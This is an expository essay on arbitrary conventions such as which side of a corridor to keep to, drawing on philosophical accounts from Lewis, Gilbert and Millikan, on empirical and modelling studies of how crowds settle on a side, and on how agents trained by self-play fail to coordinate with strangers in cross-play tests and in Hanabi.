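# Arbitrary conventions and coordination between people and AI agents in shared spaces

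## What makes a rule a convention

A convention is a regularity in behaviour that people follow because others do, even though another would have worked about as well. Examples include which side of a corridor people walk on and which side of the road they drive on. David Hume gave the first systematic account of such rules in the eighteenth century, and philosophers and game theorists took the subject up again in the 1960s. It has since become a practical matter for engineers, because robots and software agents now work among people who already have conventions. A machine that follows different ones can do its own task well and still collide with people, block their way or offend them.

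Two people who meet head-on in a corridor show the structure in its simplest form. Call them Ana and Ben. Each can keep to their own right or their own left. If both keep right they pass, and if both keep left they pass. If one keeps right and the other keeps left, they end up at the same wall, face to face. Give each of them 1 point for a clean pass and 0 for a block, with Ana's score first in each cell:

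| | Ben keeps right | Ben keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| Ana keeps right | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ana keeps left | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

An equilibrium is a set of actions, one for each party, in which nobody would gain by being the only one to change. Both keeping right is an equilibrium, because Ana's payoff would drop from 1 to 0 if she alone switched, and so would Ben's if he alone did. Both keeping left is also an equilibrium. This is a coordination problem, a situation in which each party does best by matching its action to the others' and more than one matching choice would work.

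Suppose a newcomer enters a building where a share *p* of the people keep right and the rest keep left, and cannot tell in advance which side an approaching person will take. Keeping right earns 1 if the other person also keeps right and 0 otherwise, so it earns *p* on average. Keeping left earns 1 − *p*. At *p* = 0.7, the newcomer gets an average of 0.7 per meeting on the right and 0.3 on the left, and should keep right. If 70 per cent of the same people kept left instead, the newcomer should keep left, because neither side has any merit of its own in this calculation.

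A settled rule has value even when neither side is better in itself. If everyone in the building picks a side at random, half of all meetings end in a block and the average score is 0.5. When 70 per cent keep right, two people drawn at random match with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. When everyone keeps right, the score is 1. Having a settled rule is therefore worth half a point more per person per meeting than choosing at random, but a rule of keeping right is worth no more than a rule of keeping left. A rule is arbitrary here if everyone could have adopted a different version with little or no loss, although one person who departs alone from a settled rule still loses the full point.

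The zeros in the table slightly overstate how bad a mismatch is, since alert people can do without a rule. *Convention for One* (2026), a philosophical note, points out that pedestrians could walk anywhere and adjust as they go, and that a keep-right convention mainly saves them mental effort. A mismatch between people usually leads only to an awkward shuffle.

A person needs more confidence to follow the majority when a mismatch on that side is more harmful. Suppose the right-hand side of the corridor runs along an unfenced drop, so that anyone who keeps right and is blocked loses 8 points. Keeping right then earns *p* − 8(1 − *p*), while keeping left still earns 1 − *p*, so keeping right is better only when *p* is above 0.9. The newcomer at 0.7 should go left, against the majority. In *Convention* (1969), the starting point for most later work, the philosopher David Lewis gives examples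 in which the confidence a person needs before joining in rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the same way.

### Lewis's definition

Lewis had a puzzle about language in view. Words seem to mean what they do by convention, yet nobody could have agreed on the first language without already having one to agree in. He needed an account of convention that did not rest on agreement, and he built it from coordination problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007, revised 2024) gives his full definition. A regularity R among the members of a population, in a situation that keeps recurring, is a convention when the following five things hold and are common knowledge among them:

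1. All the members follow R.
2. Each member expects the rest to follow it.
3. The members largely agree in how they rank the possible combinations of actions.
4. Everyone prefers general conformity to R, provided that at least all but one conform.
5. Some other regularity, R′, is incompatible with R, and everyone would prefer general conformity to R′ if at least all but one conformed to that.

Let R be keeping right in the corridor. Clause 1 excludes the building where only 70 per cent of people keep right. The newcomer there has a good reason to keep right, but the building has no convention yet. Lewis later allowed occasional exceptions, but far fewer than 30 per cent. Clause 2 gives each walker's reason for conforming. Clause 3 excludes situations in which the parties mostly want opposite things.

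Clause 4 is stricter than equilibrium because it also requires that Ana not want Ben to depart from the rule. Lewis gives the example of a party where many guests want to dress like the majority but would also enjoy having a few oddly dressed people to sneer at. If everyone dresses alike, nobody regrets their own clothes, so the result is an equilibrium. Lewis does not call it a convention, however, because the guests who would enjoy sneering wish somebody else had dressed differently. In the corridor, Ana has no such wish, because Ben's mistake would block her too.

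This clause has drawn heavy criticism because it excludes rules that settle competing claims. In an example from the economist Robert Sugden, as the encyclopedia reports it, two people want the same item, and each can fight for it or yield. "Fight if you already hold it, otherwise yield" is an equilibrium, and Sugden argues that it could well become established. But a holder who follows it does not want the other person to fight too, so clause 4 fails. Sugden proposes dropping the clause. That seems better for studying shared spaces, where "whoever is already in the doorway goes first" looks just as conventional as "keep right".

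Clause 5 makes the rule arbitrary. Everybody eats and sleeps, but these are not conventions, because people would not switch to an alternative just because others had. The clause does not require the alternatives to be equally good. In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system for some years cut off every local call after three minutes, and residents settled on a rule that the original caller would ring back. Having the called party ring back would also have restored the calls, but it would have been slightly less convenient, since the original caller had already found the number once. Several later writers, including the philosopher Cailin O'Connor, conclude that arbitrariness comes in degrees, depending on how likely each possible solution was to emerge.

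### Focal points and precedent

The five clauses describe a convention that already exists, but they don't explain how Ana and Ben find the same side at their first meeting. Reasoning alone does not solve that problem, because every argument for the right is equally an argument for the left. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to pick out one equilibrium by pure reasoning. In their theory, both players in a symmetrical game of this kind randomise, so Ana and Ben would block each other half the time on average.

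The economist Thomas Schelling asked subjects to choose a time and place to meet a friend in New York City on a given day, with no chance to confer. Most chose noon at Grand Central Station. A focal point is an option like this one, which people pick without communicating because it stands out to all of them. Lewis remarks that a focal point could even be uniquely bad, as long as the parties notice its uniqueness and expect each other to notice.

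Lewis treats precedent as one more way for an option to stand out. Nothing in a plain corridor marks one side as the obvious choice, but if people have passed each other there before, the side that worked last time stands out for that reason. Each success adds a precedent, which strengthens the expectation that people will do the same again and so leads to more successes. This happens whether the first success came from luck or agreement.

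Following a precedent requires the parties to agree on what counts as doing the same thing again. Suppose that yesterday Ana was walking north and Ben south, and both kept right, which put Ana by the east wall and Ben by the west. Today they are walking the other way. "Do what worked yesterday" could mean that each keeps right, or that each stays by the same wall as before. Either reading works if they share it, but if Ana follows one and Ben the other, they meet at the same wall. Lewis makes this point with a dropped telephone call. "I called back" and "the original caller called back" can describe the same event, but if the other person places the next call and it drops, repeating them would have different people calling back. People mostly avoid this problem because they notice the same similarities, and because a second or third precedent usually rules out one of the readings.

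Sugden has turned this into a general criticism of models of learning. Two learners can extrapolate differently from the same data, but most models implicitly assume that they will not. For example, a robot that stores positions as coordinates on a floor plan, and has only ever watched people walk north, could learn "stay by the east wall" from the same observations that teach a person "keep right".

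In *Rationality and Salience*, Margaret Gilbert (1989) goes further and denies that reason recommends the focal option at all. That Grand Central Station stands out gives Ana a reason to go there only if she expects Ben to go, and Ben has a reason to go only if he expects Ana to. When people follow what stands out, Gilbert writes, "We act blindly." Her argument looks logically correct. People can still meet at Grand Central, but the argument implies that a designer cannot count on good reasoning alone to lead a machine to human focal points. The machine also has to share, or have learned, what stands out to people.

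### How much the parties must know

Common knowledge is a demanding condition because it requires that everyone in a group know something, that everyone know that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Ana keeps right because she expects Ben to, and she can form that expectation by putting herself in his place and asking what he expects of her. Lewis included the condition because each further layer of expectation gives her another reason to keep right, which makes the rule more stable. He thought expectations beyond about the fourth layer were rare. In a later journal reply to a critic, also titled *Convention*, Lewis (1976) added that the expectations can be unconscious in the everyday sense, since a person has them if they would show up as soon as the question arose.

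The newcomer's calculation needed none of these layers, only *p*, a frequency that anyone can estimate by standing in the corridor and counting. Critics of the common knowledge condition make a similar point. *Common Knowledge and Convention* notes that evolutionary analyses do without common knowledge in certain classes of games, although the assumption may still belong in a faithful description of social life. *Uncommon Knowledge*, an Oxford dissertation, argues against the importance of common knowledge in explaining social behaviour generally. The philosopher Tyler Burge objects to a related requirement, that the parties know of an alternative. He imagines an isolated people whose religion leads them to believe, wrongly, that theirs is the only possible language, and their language is still conventional.

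Expectations about what others expect do matter when a rule is about to change. If the building manager posts a notice telling everyone to keep left from Monday, people's past behavior becomes a misleading guide to what they will do. Ana should switch only if she thinks that Ben has read the notice and that he expects her to have read it. So common knowledge looks more like one of the things that can start or change a convention than like part of what a convention is.

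Gilbert herself objects that people could have all the knowledge Lewis describes and still lack the standing to hold each other to a rule, which she considers part of convention in the everyday sense. Her model is a pair of travelling companions, who are answerable to each other for keeping together, unlike two strangers who share a seat on a train. She defines a convention as a principle of action that a group has jointly accepted. In *Social Convention Revisited*, Gilbert (2008) describes conformity as something the parties owe one another, so anyone who breaks the rule wrongs the rest. On this account, a convention of sending thank-you notes can survive in a circle where hardly anyone sends them, which Lewis's clause 1 rules out. In the same article she allows that the two accounts are compatible and that a student of social order should neglect neither. That seems right, since hardly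 anyone feels wronged by a person who drifts to the wrong side of a corridor, but people in a queue feel wronged by someone who pushes in.

Ruth Millikan's *Language Conventions Made Simple* (1998) gives a simpler account, in which a convention is a pattern that people reproduce and that spreads partly through the weight of precedent, not because it works better than the alternatives. People reproduce a pattern, in her sense, when earlier cases influence what they do, so that if those cases had been different, their behaviour would have been different too. A way of shaking hands is a convention, but loosening a stuck lid in hot water is not, even though children learn it from their parents, since the trick spreads because it works. Her conventions require only copying, without beliefs about other people or rational support of any kind, and much everyday behaviour does look like that. But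 copying alone doesn't explain why people would give up one side of the road as soon as they expected everyone else to use the other, which Lewis says he would do as a driver and which is sensible given the payoffs in the table.

The three accounts disagree about a robot that has no beliefs about other people's beliefs. Suppose one such robot has a fixed instruction to keep right, while another counts the people it meets and uses whichever side is more common. In the building with *p* = 0.7, both keep right and both score 0.7. In a building where only 20 per cent of people keep right, the fixed robot scores 0.2 and the counting robot scores 0.8.

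On Lewis's account, neither robot is a full party to the convention. He says a child who conforms without reason is "not party" to it, and in the 1976 reply he discusses a man who programs machines to address his envelopes with the usual spacing. The man, but not his machines, belongs to the population in which the convention prevails. By the same reasoning, the party in the corridor is whoever instructed the fixed robot. The counting robot comes closer, since it has an expectation of a kind and would act differently if others did, but it still lacks the layers. On Gilbert's account, it is hard to see how either robot could owe anyone anything by itself, so a complaint about it would have to go to its operator. Millikan's account depends on where the behaviour came from. A robot trained on recordings of the building's walkers reproduces their pattern as truly as a child does, because it would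 have learned to keep left if they had kept left. Ben scores the same with any of these robots whichever account is correct, because he needs to know only which side the robot will take.

### Habits, laws and social norms

People can follow a convention out of habit. A behaviour is merely a habit if it would continue even after everyone else changed what they did. Lewis's example in the reply is eating soup with a spoon, which people do without thinking. They would start to think about it if they came to expect everyone else to pour soup into their mouths through funnels, and the habit continues undisturbed only because they don't expect this.

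*Convention for One* disputes even that boundary. A man with a two-door chicken coop always uses the front door in winter, because repeated trips keep the snow trampled down along one path, though the back door would have worked as well. The note treats this as coordination between his past and future selves, and so as a convention with a population of one, while granting that the category has no sharp boundary. That may be right, but the man's behaviour doesn't depend on what other people do, and that distinction matters a good deal when designing a robot to move among people.

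Laws often back conventions without creating them. American drivers who keep left risk a fine as well as a crash. Lewis argues that the fine makes no important difference, because he would drive on the left if he expected the others to, whether or not police were patrolling the highway. The penalty is superfluous when it agrees with the convention, and when the two conflict, the danger of a collision outweighs the penalty.

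A social norm is a rule kept in place partly by approval and disapproval, so that breaking it counts as a wrong and not only as a mistake. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has shown that disapproval can turn a conflict between private and common interest into a coordination problem. Suppose two neighbours share a corridor, and each can either store boxes in it or keep it clear. If both keep it clear they get 2 each, and if both store boxes they get 1 each. If only one stores boxes, that one gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each does better by storing boxes whatever the other does, so both store boxes and get 1. Now suppose a neighbour who keeps the corridor clear reproaches one who does not, and the reproach lowers the offender's payoff by 2. Storing boxes beside a tidy neighbour then yields 1, less than the 2 from keeping the corridor clear, so both keeping it clear becomes an equilibrium.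 Both storing boxes remains an equilibrium too, because neither neighbour is then in a position to reproach the other, and tidying up alone still yields 0.

Lewis expected conventions to become norms, because breaking one goes against what others expect and prefer, and they tend to think worse of whoever does it. Gilbert replies that a convention can tend to become a norm without being one, and that a group could keep up a convention in Lewis's sense without ever reproaching anyone. Conventions and norms also differ in who loses when someone breaks them. A person who keeps left among people who keep right loses as much as the person coming the other way, whereas someone who breaks a norm often gains, at least until others react.

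### Three tests that use behaviour alone

All of these distinctions depend on what people expect, prefer or resent, so they are hard to apply when some of the parties are machines. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) avoids relying on psychology. It discusses groups of language models and borrows its approach from researchers who study norms among animals and cannot ask their subjects what they think. It uses "norm" broadly enough to include driving on a particular side of the road, so its tests apply to conventions as well as social norms.

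To test for regularity, an experimenter checks whether variation in the behaviour shrinks across the population. To test for social maintenance, the experimenter removes the members' means of affecting anything the others have a stake in, and watches whether the regularity disappears. An agent is defined as having a stake in something if it changes its behaviour when that thing is threatened, so the experimenter need not decide whether the agent really cares. A regularity that survives the removal can still count if the same community maintained it earlier. To test for multiple equilibria, the experimenter runs the system many times from similar starting conditions and checks whether it settles on different behaviour in different runs.

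| | Regularity | Social maintenance | Multiple equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving side | yes | yes | yes |
| The only water hole in a dry landscape | yes | no | no |
| Queueing in order of arrival | yes | probably | probably |

The rule about which side of the road to drive on meets every condition for a convention. Drivers affect each other's safety whenever they meet. If each drove alone on a private copy of the road, most would keep to the usual side for a time out of habit, but nothing would correct a driver who drifted or teach a new one. Countries have settled on different sides based on historical precedent.

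When animals all drink at the only water hole for miles, the landscape fixes their behaviour, and each would still drink there if the others were gone. Anagnou and Salge call this environmental scaffolding. If there were two equally good water holes, and herds chased off any member that drank at the wrong one, the choice of water hole would be a convention.

They do not discuss queues, so the last row of the table is an application of their tests, not a finding. Without objections, glares or bodies in the way, a person in a hurry would gain by walking to the front, and the line would probably not last. This makes the payoffs in queues different from those in the corridor. People could also be served in other orders, such as by age or urgency, but only observation can settle whether similar groups starting from scratch would arrive at different ones.

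The multiple-equilibria test is useful in cases where people affect one another's behaviour but always end up with the same outcome. Trading firms, for example, race to react to prices. On the route between Chicago and New York, a dedicated cable cut the round trip for a signal from 16 milliseconds to 13, and microwave links then cut it to 8.5. Each firm's speed hurts the others, but the race can end only at the fastest speed that technology allows. Many real rules fall between this case and the choice of which side of the road to drive on, because circumstances narrow the options and history determines which of the remaining ones people adopt. One example is the distance people like to keep from strangers, which matters for any robot that moves among them. Across 42 countries, people in warmer climates prefer to stand closer, but Hungary differs markedly from its neighbours Ukraine and Slovakia,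 which have similar weather.

The tests also distinguish the two robots more clearly. The robot with the fixed instruction affects the people it meets, but nothing they do changes its behaviour, so it has no stake that they could act on and takes no part in maintaining the rule. The counting robot changes its behaviour when people change theirs, so it does take part, even though it has no beliefs about what others believe. Anagnou and Salge use a separate term, "emulated regularity", for cases like a robot that learned to keep right from recordings and then stopped learning. The robot reproduces the result of a rule that people maintained elsewhere.

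Their approach and Lewis's definition classify some rules differently. Suppose measurements showed that walkers slightly prefer the right, and that every crowd starting from scratch therefore ends up keeping right. Under Lewis's clause 5, keeping right is still a convention, because everyone would rather keep left if nearly everyone else did. Anagnou and Salge would say that it is not a norm, because they disregard an alternative that would be stable once established but that no group ever reaches from similar starting conditions. Each view is consistent with the possibility that, if the preference is slight enough and the building's manager got everyone to keep left at once, they would continue to do so, although they would never have started by themselves.

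## How crowds settle on a side

Many crowds end up keeping to one side without anyone directing them to. In the physicist Dirk Helbing's *A Mathematical Model for the Behavior of Pedestrians* (1991), a walker who could get round an oncoming person about as easily on either side goes right with a certain probability and otherwise goes left. Helbing assumes that people learn by trial and error what works in a standard situation and afterwards do it automatically, without reasoning it out.

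A later review, *Collective information processing and pattern formation in swarms, flocks and crowds* (Moussaid, Garnier and colleagues, 2009), describes how a crowd can develop a preference for one side. At first, people choose each side equally often. After a successful pass, a walker is more likely to use the same side next time, and a side succeeds more often when more of the other walkers use it. Any slight majority that arises by chance therefore tends to grow.

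### How a chance majority grows

The following rule is cruder than Helbing's equations, but it shows how fast a lead can grow. Let *p* be the share of people who choose the right today, and let them meet at random. Both people choose the right in a share *p*² of meetings, both choose the left in (1 − *p*)², and the rest end in a block. Suppose that people remember only the passes that worked and copy those tomorrow. The share choosing the right is then

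*p*′ = *p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²)

With *p* at 0.55, 10,000 meetings produce 3,025 clean passes on the right, 2,025 on the left and 4,950 blocks. The right accounts for 60 per cent of the clean passes, so *p* rises to 0.60. The next three rounds take it to 0.69, 0.83 and 0.96. A crowd that starts at 0.45 falls to 0.04 in the same four rounds.

A crowd split exactly evenly between two sides would stay that way, but an exactly even split is unlikely. If 100 people each toss a coin to pick a side, they split 50–50 only about 8 per cent of the time, and more than a third of the time the split is 55–45 or more lopsided. The crowd can then settle on one side without anyone wanting a common side or noticing that a majority exists.

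In Helbing's *A Mathematical Model for Behavioral Changes by Pair Interactions*, an even split between sides becomes unstable only above a certain threshold. His *A stochastic behavioral model and a 'microscopic' foundation of evolutionary game theory* adds chance and explains the threshold as the point where people's choices depend strongly enough on one another for a majority side to form.

### How mistakes can overturn a settled side

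In *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), the economist H. Peyton Young studied what happens after a population has settled on a convention. In his model, different people repeatedly play the same coordination game. Each chooses the best reply to an incomplete sample of what others did in the past, but sometimes someone makes a mistake. The players need no common knowledge and very little rationality. In the 1991 working-paper version, Young notes that the population converges on one convention if nobody makes mistakes, but mistakes occasionally cause it to switch to another.

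An example with invented numbers shows why switches are rare. Suppose everyone in the corridor keeps right, each walker copies the majority of the last five people they met, and one choice in 100 is a mistake. Ana will be misled into going left only if at least three of her five went left, which has a probability of about 1 in 100,000. That would change only Ana, but the whole crowd switches only if several people are misled close together, so that their moves to the left mislead others in turn. If five choices in 100 are mistakes, the chance that Ana is misled rises to a little more than 1 in 1,000.

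Mistakes also favour the better of two conventions. Suppose a clean pass is worth 2 points on the right and 1 on the left. If everyone keeps left, two mistaken rights among Ana's five are enough to make the right her better bet, since 0.4 × 2 is more than 0.6 × 1. If everyone keeps right, it takes four mistaken lefts to move her. At one mistake in 100, the probability of two mistakes among the five is about 1 in 1,000, and the probability of four is about 1 in 20 million. Young proved that when mistakes are very rare, a population will typically play one equilibrium almost all of the time in the long run, and he showed how to calculate which. So if people slightly prefer the right and a manager moves them all to the left, they will stay there for a while, but probably not for ever. The theorem concerns the very long run, however, and a town could take centuries to switch back. In a corridor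 where the two sides are equally good, neither has this advantage, and the side a visitor finds in use depends on history.

### From a single meeting to two lanes

*Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds* (Moussaïd, Helbing and colleagues, 2009) measured how people choose a side. Forty volunteers aged 18 to 30 walked back and forth along a corridor 7.88 metres long and 1.75 metres wide in a Bordeaux hospital, while three cameras tracked coloured balls on their shoulders. They walked alone, then with another person standing still in the middle, and then with another person walking towards them from the far end.

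Walkers kept their speed and veered away when the other person was more than about 25 centimetres off to one side. They slowed markedly only when the two were almost directly in line, which was also the only time they had a real choice of side. They slightly preferred to pass a stationary person on the right, and this preference was much stronger when both people were moving.

Part of that increase would occur without any learning. Suppose Ana and Ben each lean to the right 60 per cent of the time, and both choose again after each mismatch until they match. On each try, they match on the right with probability 0.36 and on the left with probability 0.16, so they end up passing on the right 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69 per cent, of the time. This is the same calculation as the update rule, but within a single meeting. Figures from pairs of walkers therefore overstate how strongly each person leans,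 and are not directly comparable with figures from people walking round an obstacle.

Moussaïd and colleagues then filmed a busy shopping street in Bordeaux for half an hour and tracked 2,670 pedestrians. The crowd had divided into two lanes, one in each direction, and people used the left and right of the street very differently. A simulation reproduced this pattern when each walker had the small rightward bias estimated from the corridor. When all the simulated walkers went the same way, they spread evenly across the street. Two-way traffic also spread almost evenly when there were few people, so the bias shows up in a crowd only if people meet often enough.

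Lanes can form within moments, even among people who have no shared side and have learned nothing about each other. Anyone who happens to fall in behind a person going the same way has fewer people to dodge and tends to stay there. The review by Moussaid and colleagues separates this quick process from the slower one in which a population acquires a common side. The slower process determines where the lanes form.

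A shared bias also reduces the number of lanes. In *Lane formation in an active particle model with chirality for pedestrian traffic*, Bodrova, Al Najim and Brilliantov (2022) simulated 11,520 walkers in a long corridor, half going each way. At one person per 50 square metres, the walkers moved in no particular order. At about one person per 2.3 square metres, and with almost no bias, they formed several lanes. With a stronger bias to the right at the same density, they formed two. When a tenth of the walkers had the opposite bias, the two main lanes remained, but that minority formed narrow lanes along the walls.

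### Why real crowds stop short of unanimity

The update rule ends with close to 100 per cent of people on one side, but measured shares are far lower. Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Go left or right?*, ran an experiment with 64 people in Beijing. Groups of 8, 16, 32 and 64 stood evenly spaced around a circle, 5 or 10 metres in radius, and all walked at once to the point directly opposite. Everyone's shortest path ran through the centre, so they had to go round the crowd that formed there on one side or the other. Each combination of group size and radius was run four times, and people went round on the right in 68.75 per cent of the 960 walks.

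One possible reason is that many choices have nothing to do with what worked before. Suppose that in every round a share *e* of choices are coin tosses, while the rest follow the update rule. The majority then stops growing at ½(1 + √(1 − 2*e*)):

| Share of choices made at random | Share on the majority side once it settles |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 95% |
| 20% | 89% |
| 30% | 82% |
| 40% | 72% |
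| 50% or more | 50% (no majority side) |

By this calculation, a crowd would settle at 68.75 per cent if people made 43 per cent of their choices at random. That is a lot of randomness, and the Beijing data are evidence against it as the whole explanation. People there averaged 15 walks each. If everyone had the same 68.75 per cent chance of going right on each walk, only about 1 person in 280 would go right on all 15. But 5 of the 64 people went right every time, and one went left every time. Individuals evidently have different leanings, which a crowd's average doesn't show.

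*Symmetry Breaking in Pedestrian Dynamics* (Morton and Hendy, 2016) models a crowd in which each walker prefers one side, often strongly, but also watches which side nearby people take. In the simulations, 60 walkers, half going each way, shared a corridor 20 metres long and 2 metres wide. When walkers gave others' choices twice the weight of their own preference, a common side could emerge within ten seconds, even though the population had no overall bias. The calculated threshold was a weight of about 1.2, and well below it no common side emerged.

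Near the threshold the crowd was only partly ordered. Walkers who got separated from the others, or who met a group with mixed habits, went back to their own preferences, which sometimes made the lanes swap sides. Once 80 per cent of walkers favoured the same side, complete disorder no longer occurred at any level of attention, and at 90 per cent the lanes were always fully ordered. By this model, a crowd in an airport or a stadium with visitors from many places should settle on a common side less strongly than a street full of locals, though Morton and Hendy did not test this on real crowds.

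Circumstances also override the convention. If Ben is already half a step to one side, Ana goes round him on the other, whatever the custom. In the smaller Beijing circle, fewer people went right as the group grew. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to walkers getting stuck on their preferred side and trying the other. Following the convention also saves little time. People who went right arrived sooner by a statistically significant margin in only four of the eight combinations of circle and group size. That gives some support to Helbing's claim that the majority side works better, but walkers who gain a second or so on some trips and nothing on others have little to learn from.

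### Handedness, traffic rules and custom

Other explanations for a common side start from the body or from the road. They can be tested by observing which side people choose when there is nobody to coordinate with. *Experimental study on the evading behavior of individual pedestrians* (Jia, Feliciani and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in Tokyo in which 32 male students walked one at a time down a corridor 3 metres wide with a wall of cardboard boxes in the middle. High partitions kept them from watching and copying each other. The wall was set to four widths, increasing from 0.42 to 1.68 metres, and the numbers going left were 20, 20, 19 and 17 respectively, a total of 76 of 128 walks, or 59 per cent.

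This is weak evidence of a leftward habit. Thirty-two coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as 20–12 about one time in five, and the four rounds are not independent because the same men walked in all of them. Another observation does fit a habit, though. Except at the widest obstacle, among men who first walked straight ahead, those who went right began to turn more than half a metre earlier than those who went left. Jia and colleagues think the men who went right may have allowed themselves more room on the side they were less used to.

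Handedness alone cannot explain why people in Bordeaux favor the right side and people in Tokyo the left, because about nine in ten people are right-handed in both places. It may still help explain why individuals within a crowd differ. Bodrova and colleagues cite research that found handedness affected which side pedestrians preferred in the United States and Britain. The Beijing experiment found no obvious pattern among left-handers, but it included only three, too few to support a firm conclusion. It also found no significant differences by sex or height, where the groups compared were larger.

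Traffic rules fit the Tokyo result better, since Japan drives on the left, and Jia and colleagues suggest both driving and the rules for passing in subway stations as possible causes. Moussaïd and colleagues reject a direct link to driving, because in parts of Great Britain people on foot keep right although cars keep left. Morton and Hendy mention reports that people in Osaka favour the opposite side from people in Tokyo, matching the side on which they stand on escalators. Both cities have the same traffic law and presumably the same proportion of left-handers, which makes this the clearest case for local custom. But the evidence comes partly from newspaper reports about escalators, and the side people stand on there may differ from the side they choose when they meet someone head-on.

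The evidence on Korea conflicts. The 2009 review by Moussaid and colleagues lists it with Japan as a place where people walk on the left, but Xiao and colleagues cite observations and a survey from 2013 in which more Koreans preferred the right. Either one source is wrong or the custom changed.

Custom is compatible with Helbing's explanation and may be a later stage of the same process. Moussaïd and colleagues think that a crowd picks a side by chance only once, and that newcomers then learn it by imitation. In *Stochastic and Boltzmann-like models for behavioral changes*, Helbing writes that such conventions often become like laws over time. A country's driving rule could have grown out of how people already walked or rode, so a match between its driving side and its walking side does not show which came first.

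Moussaïd and colleagues propose studying young children, who have had less time to learn a custom, although that raises ethical and practical problems. They also propose looking for a common side in densely populated places without cars. If people there have one, driving cannot be the cause, and if the side differs between such places, handedness is not a sufficient explanation. Following people who move abroad would be another good test, because a migrant's dominant hand stays the same while the surrounding custom changes. Comparing encounters between oncoming walkers with one-way traffic would also help, because a bodily bias toward one side should still appear in one-way traffic, where a passing convention does not apply. *Comparing Visual Motion Patterns for Pedestrian Guidance with Multi-Display Signage* (2026), which covers two field studies of moving patterns on display screens, reports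 these two kinds of walking separately.

### How far a side preference carries

The broadest recent comparison comes from *ACME* (Marpally, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of people and robots moving through public places in Germany, Japan, Singapore, Spain and the United States. Overhead cameras recorded 43.5 hours of pedestrian movement at seven sites across the four countries other than Spain. For every pair of moving people who came within 4 metres of each other, the researchers noted the direction from one to the other when they were closest.

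People in Germany and the United States overwhelmingly passed on the right in open spaces, and people at the American sites did the same in corridors. People in Japan and Singapore tended to pass on the left in open spaces and wide corridors, but less consistently, and this tendency was even weaker in narrow corridors.

Marpally and colleagues conclude that the passing side tends to match the local driving side. They cannot tell why from their data, since none of the four countries with overhead cameras combines driving on one side with walking on the other, as parts of Britain reportedly do. The weaker preference at the Asian sites is also hard to interpret. Those sites were more crowded, and people in a crowd follow one another closely, so more of the closest approaches were directly in front or behind. Including overtaking also makes the count less clear, because a person who overtakes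 Ana on her left has Ana on their own right. Apart from one science museum in Tokyo, every site was a university campus, so the figures may not hold for a railway station or a hospital.

The direction of the preference seems to hold from place to place within the United States, where studies at three universities in different states found the same side. It clearly does not hold across countries, so a robot that always keeps to the side it learned in Michigan would start out on the wrong side in Singapore. The strength of the preference generalizes less well than its direction. At the Tokyo museum, how visitors behave in the open halls is a weaker guide to how they will behave in a narrow corridor, where a robot has the least room to correct a wrong guess.

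## Agents trained only with each other

An agent that learns by trial and error needs somebody to practise with, and the cheapest partner is a copy of itself. Engineers call this self-play. What the agent learns is a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The training program repeats one loop, often for millions of rounds:

1. Put a copy of the current policy in every role, such as both walkers in a corridor.
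2. Let the copies act, and record the score.
3. Adjust the policy so that actions that led to higher scores become more likely.
4. Start again with the adjusted policy in every role.

If the policy keeps right with probability *q*, two copies pass cleanly with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which is lowest at *q* = 0.5 and rises towards both ends. A training run that starts at 0.51 therefore climbs to 1 and always keeps right, while one that starts at 0.49 falls to 0 and always keeps left. Both finish with a perfect score. A crowd in a corridor amplifies a chance lead in a similar way, but everyone in it ends up on the same side because they meet each other, which separate training runs do not.

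### Why self-play works for chess but not for corridors

Self-play has produced programs that beat the best humans at chess, Go and poker. In the two-player versions of these games, one player's gain is the other's loss, so an equilibrium strategy is safe against strangers. Suppose Ana and Ben are at an equilibrium, and Ana wins 2 points on average. Ben cannot gain by changing his strategy, and since anything Ana loses goes to Ben, neither he nor anyone who takes his place can push her average below 2. If self-play converges on an equilibrium, the agent will therefore do at least as well on average against a stranger as it did against its copy. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player who picks each option a third of the time breaks even on average against anybody.

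Keeping right in the corridor is also part of an equilibrium, but it helps Ana only if Ben keeps right too. Nothing in the training ensures that strangers use the same equilibrium.

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that self-play also provides less varied experience in cooperative tasks than in competitive ones. In a competitive game, the learner earns points by exploiting its opponent's weaknesses, so it keeps meeting new behaviour. In a cooperative game, neither copy gains by trying anything else once their choices match. A robot trained this way would rarely have met anyone on the wrong side of the corridor, so it might also be bad at recovering from a mismatch.

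### Testing with partners from other runs

In a cross-play test, experimenters run the same training method several times from different random starting points, then pair each resulting agent with every other. If five of ten corridor runs produce agents that keep right and five produce agents that keep left, each agent scores 1 with a copy of itself. Of the 90 ordered pairings between different runs, 40 match, so the cross-play score is 0.44.

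The card game Hanabi shows how large the gap can be. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and work together to build five coloured stacks in numerical order, for a maximum of 25 points. They have a limited supply of hints, each of which points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. Three wrong plays end the game. Because hints are scarce, players benefit from giving them extra meanings, and many different codes would work.

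In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hu, Lerer and colleagues trained twelve agents with a leading self-play method, three for each of four network designs. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 in cross-play, where they were paired with agents from other training runs. In one cross-play pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

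A low cross-play score proves that a training method produces incompatible agents, but agents with a high score may still coordinate badly with anyone else. If a software quirk made the agents from every training run keep right, they would get a perfect cross-play score in the corridor but still block people who keep left.

### Two versions of the stranger problem

In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010), Stone, Kaminka and colleagues challenged researchers to build an agent that can work well with teammates it has never met, which they called ad hoc teamwork. One of their examples is a pick-up football game among strangers who may not share a language. A good player soon notices if the team has no goalkeeper, or if the others are weaker, and adjusts their role.

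Stone and colleagues propose comparing two candidate agents using a pool of possible teammates. The experimenter draws a task and a team that can do it competently, removes one member at random, and tries each candidate in its place. The candidate with the higher total score after many draws is the better teammate for that pool. The designer can improve only the candidate, not its teammates. The choice of pool matters a great deal for conventions, because an agent that always passes on the same side does well only among walkers who mostly do the same.

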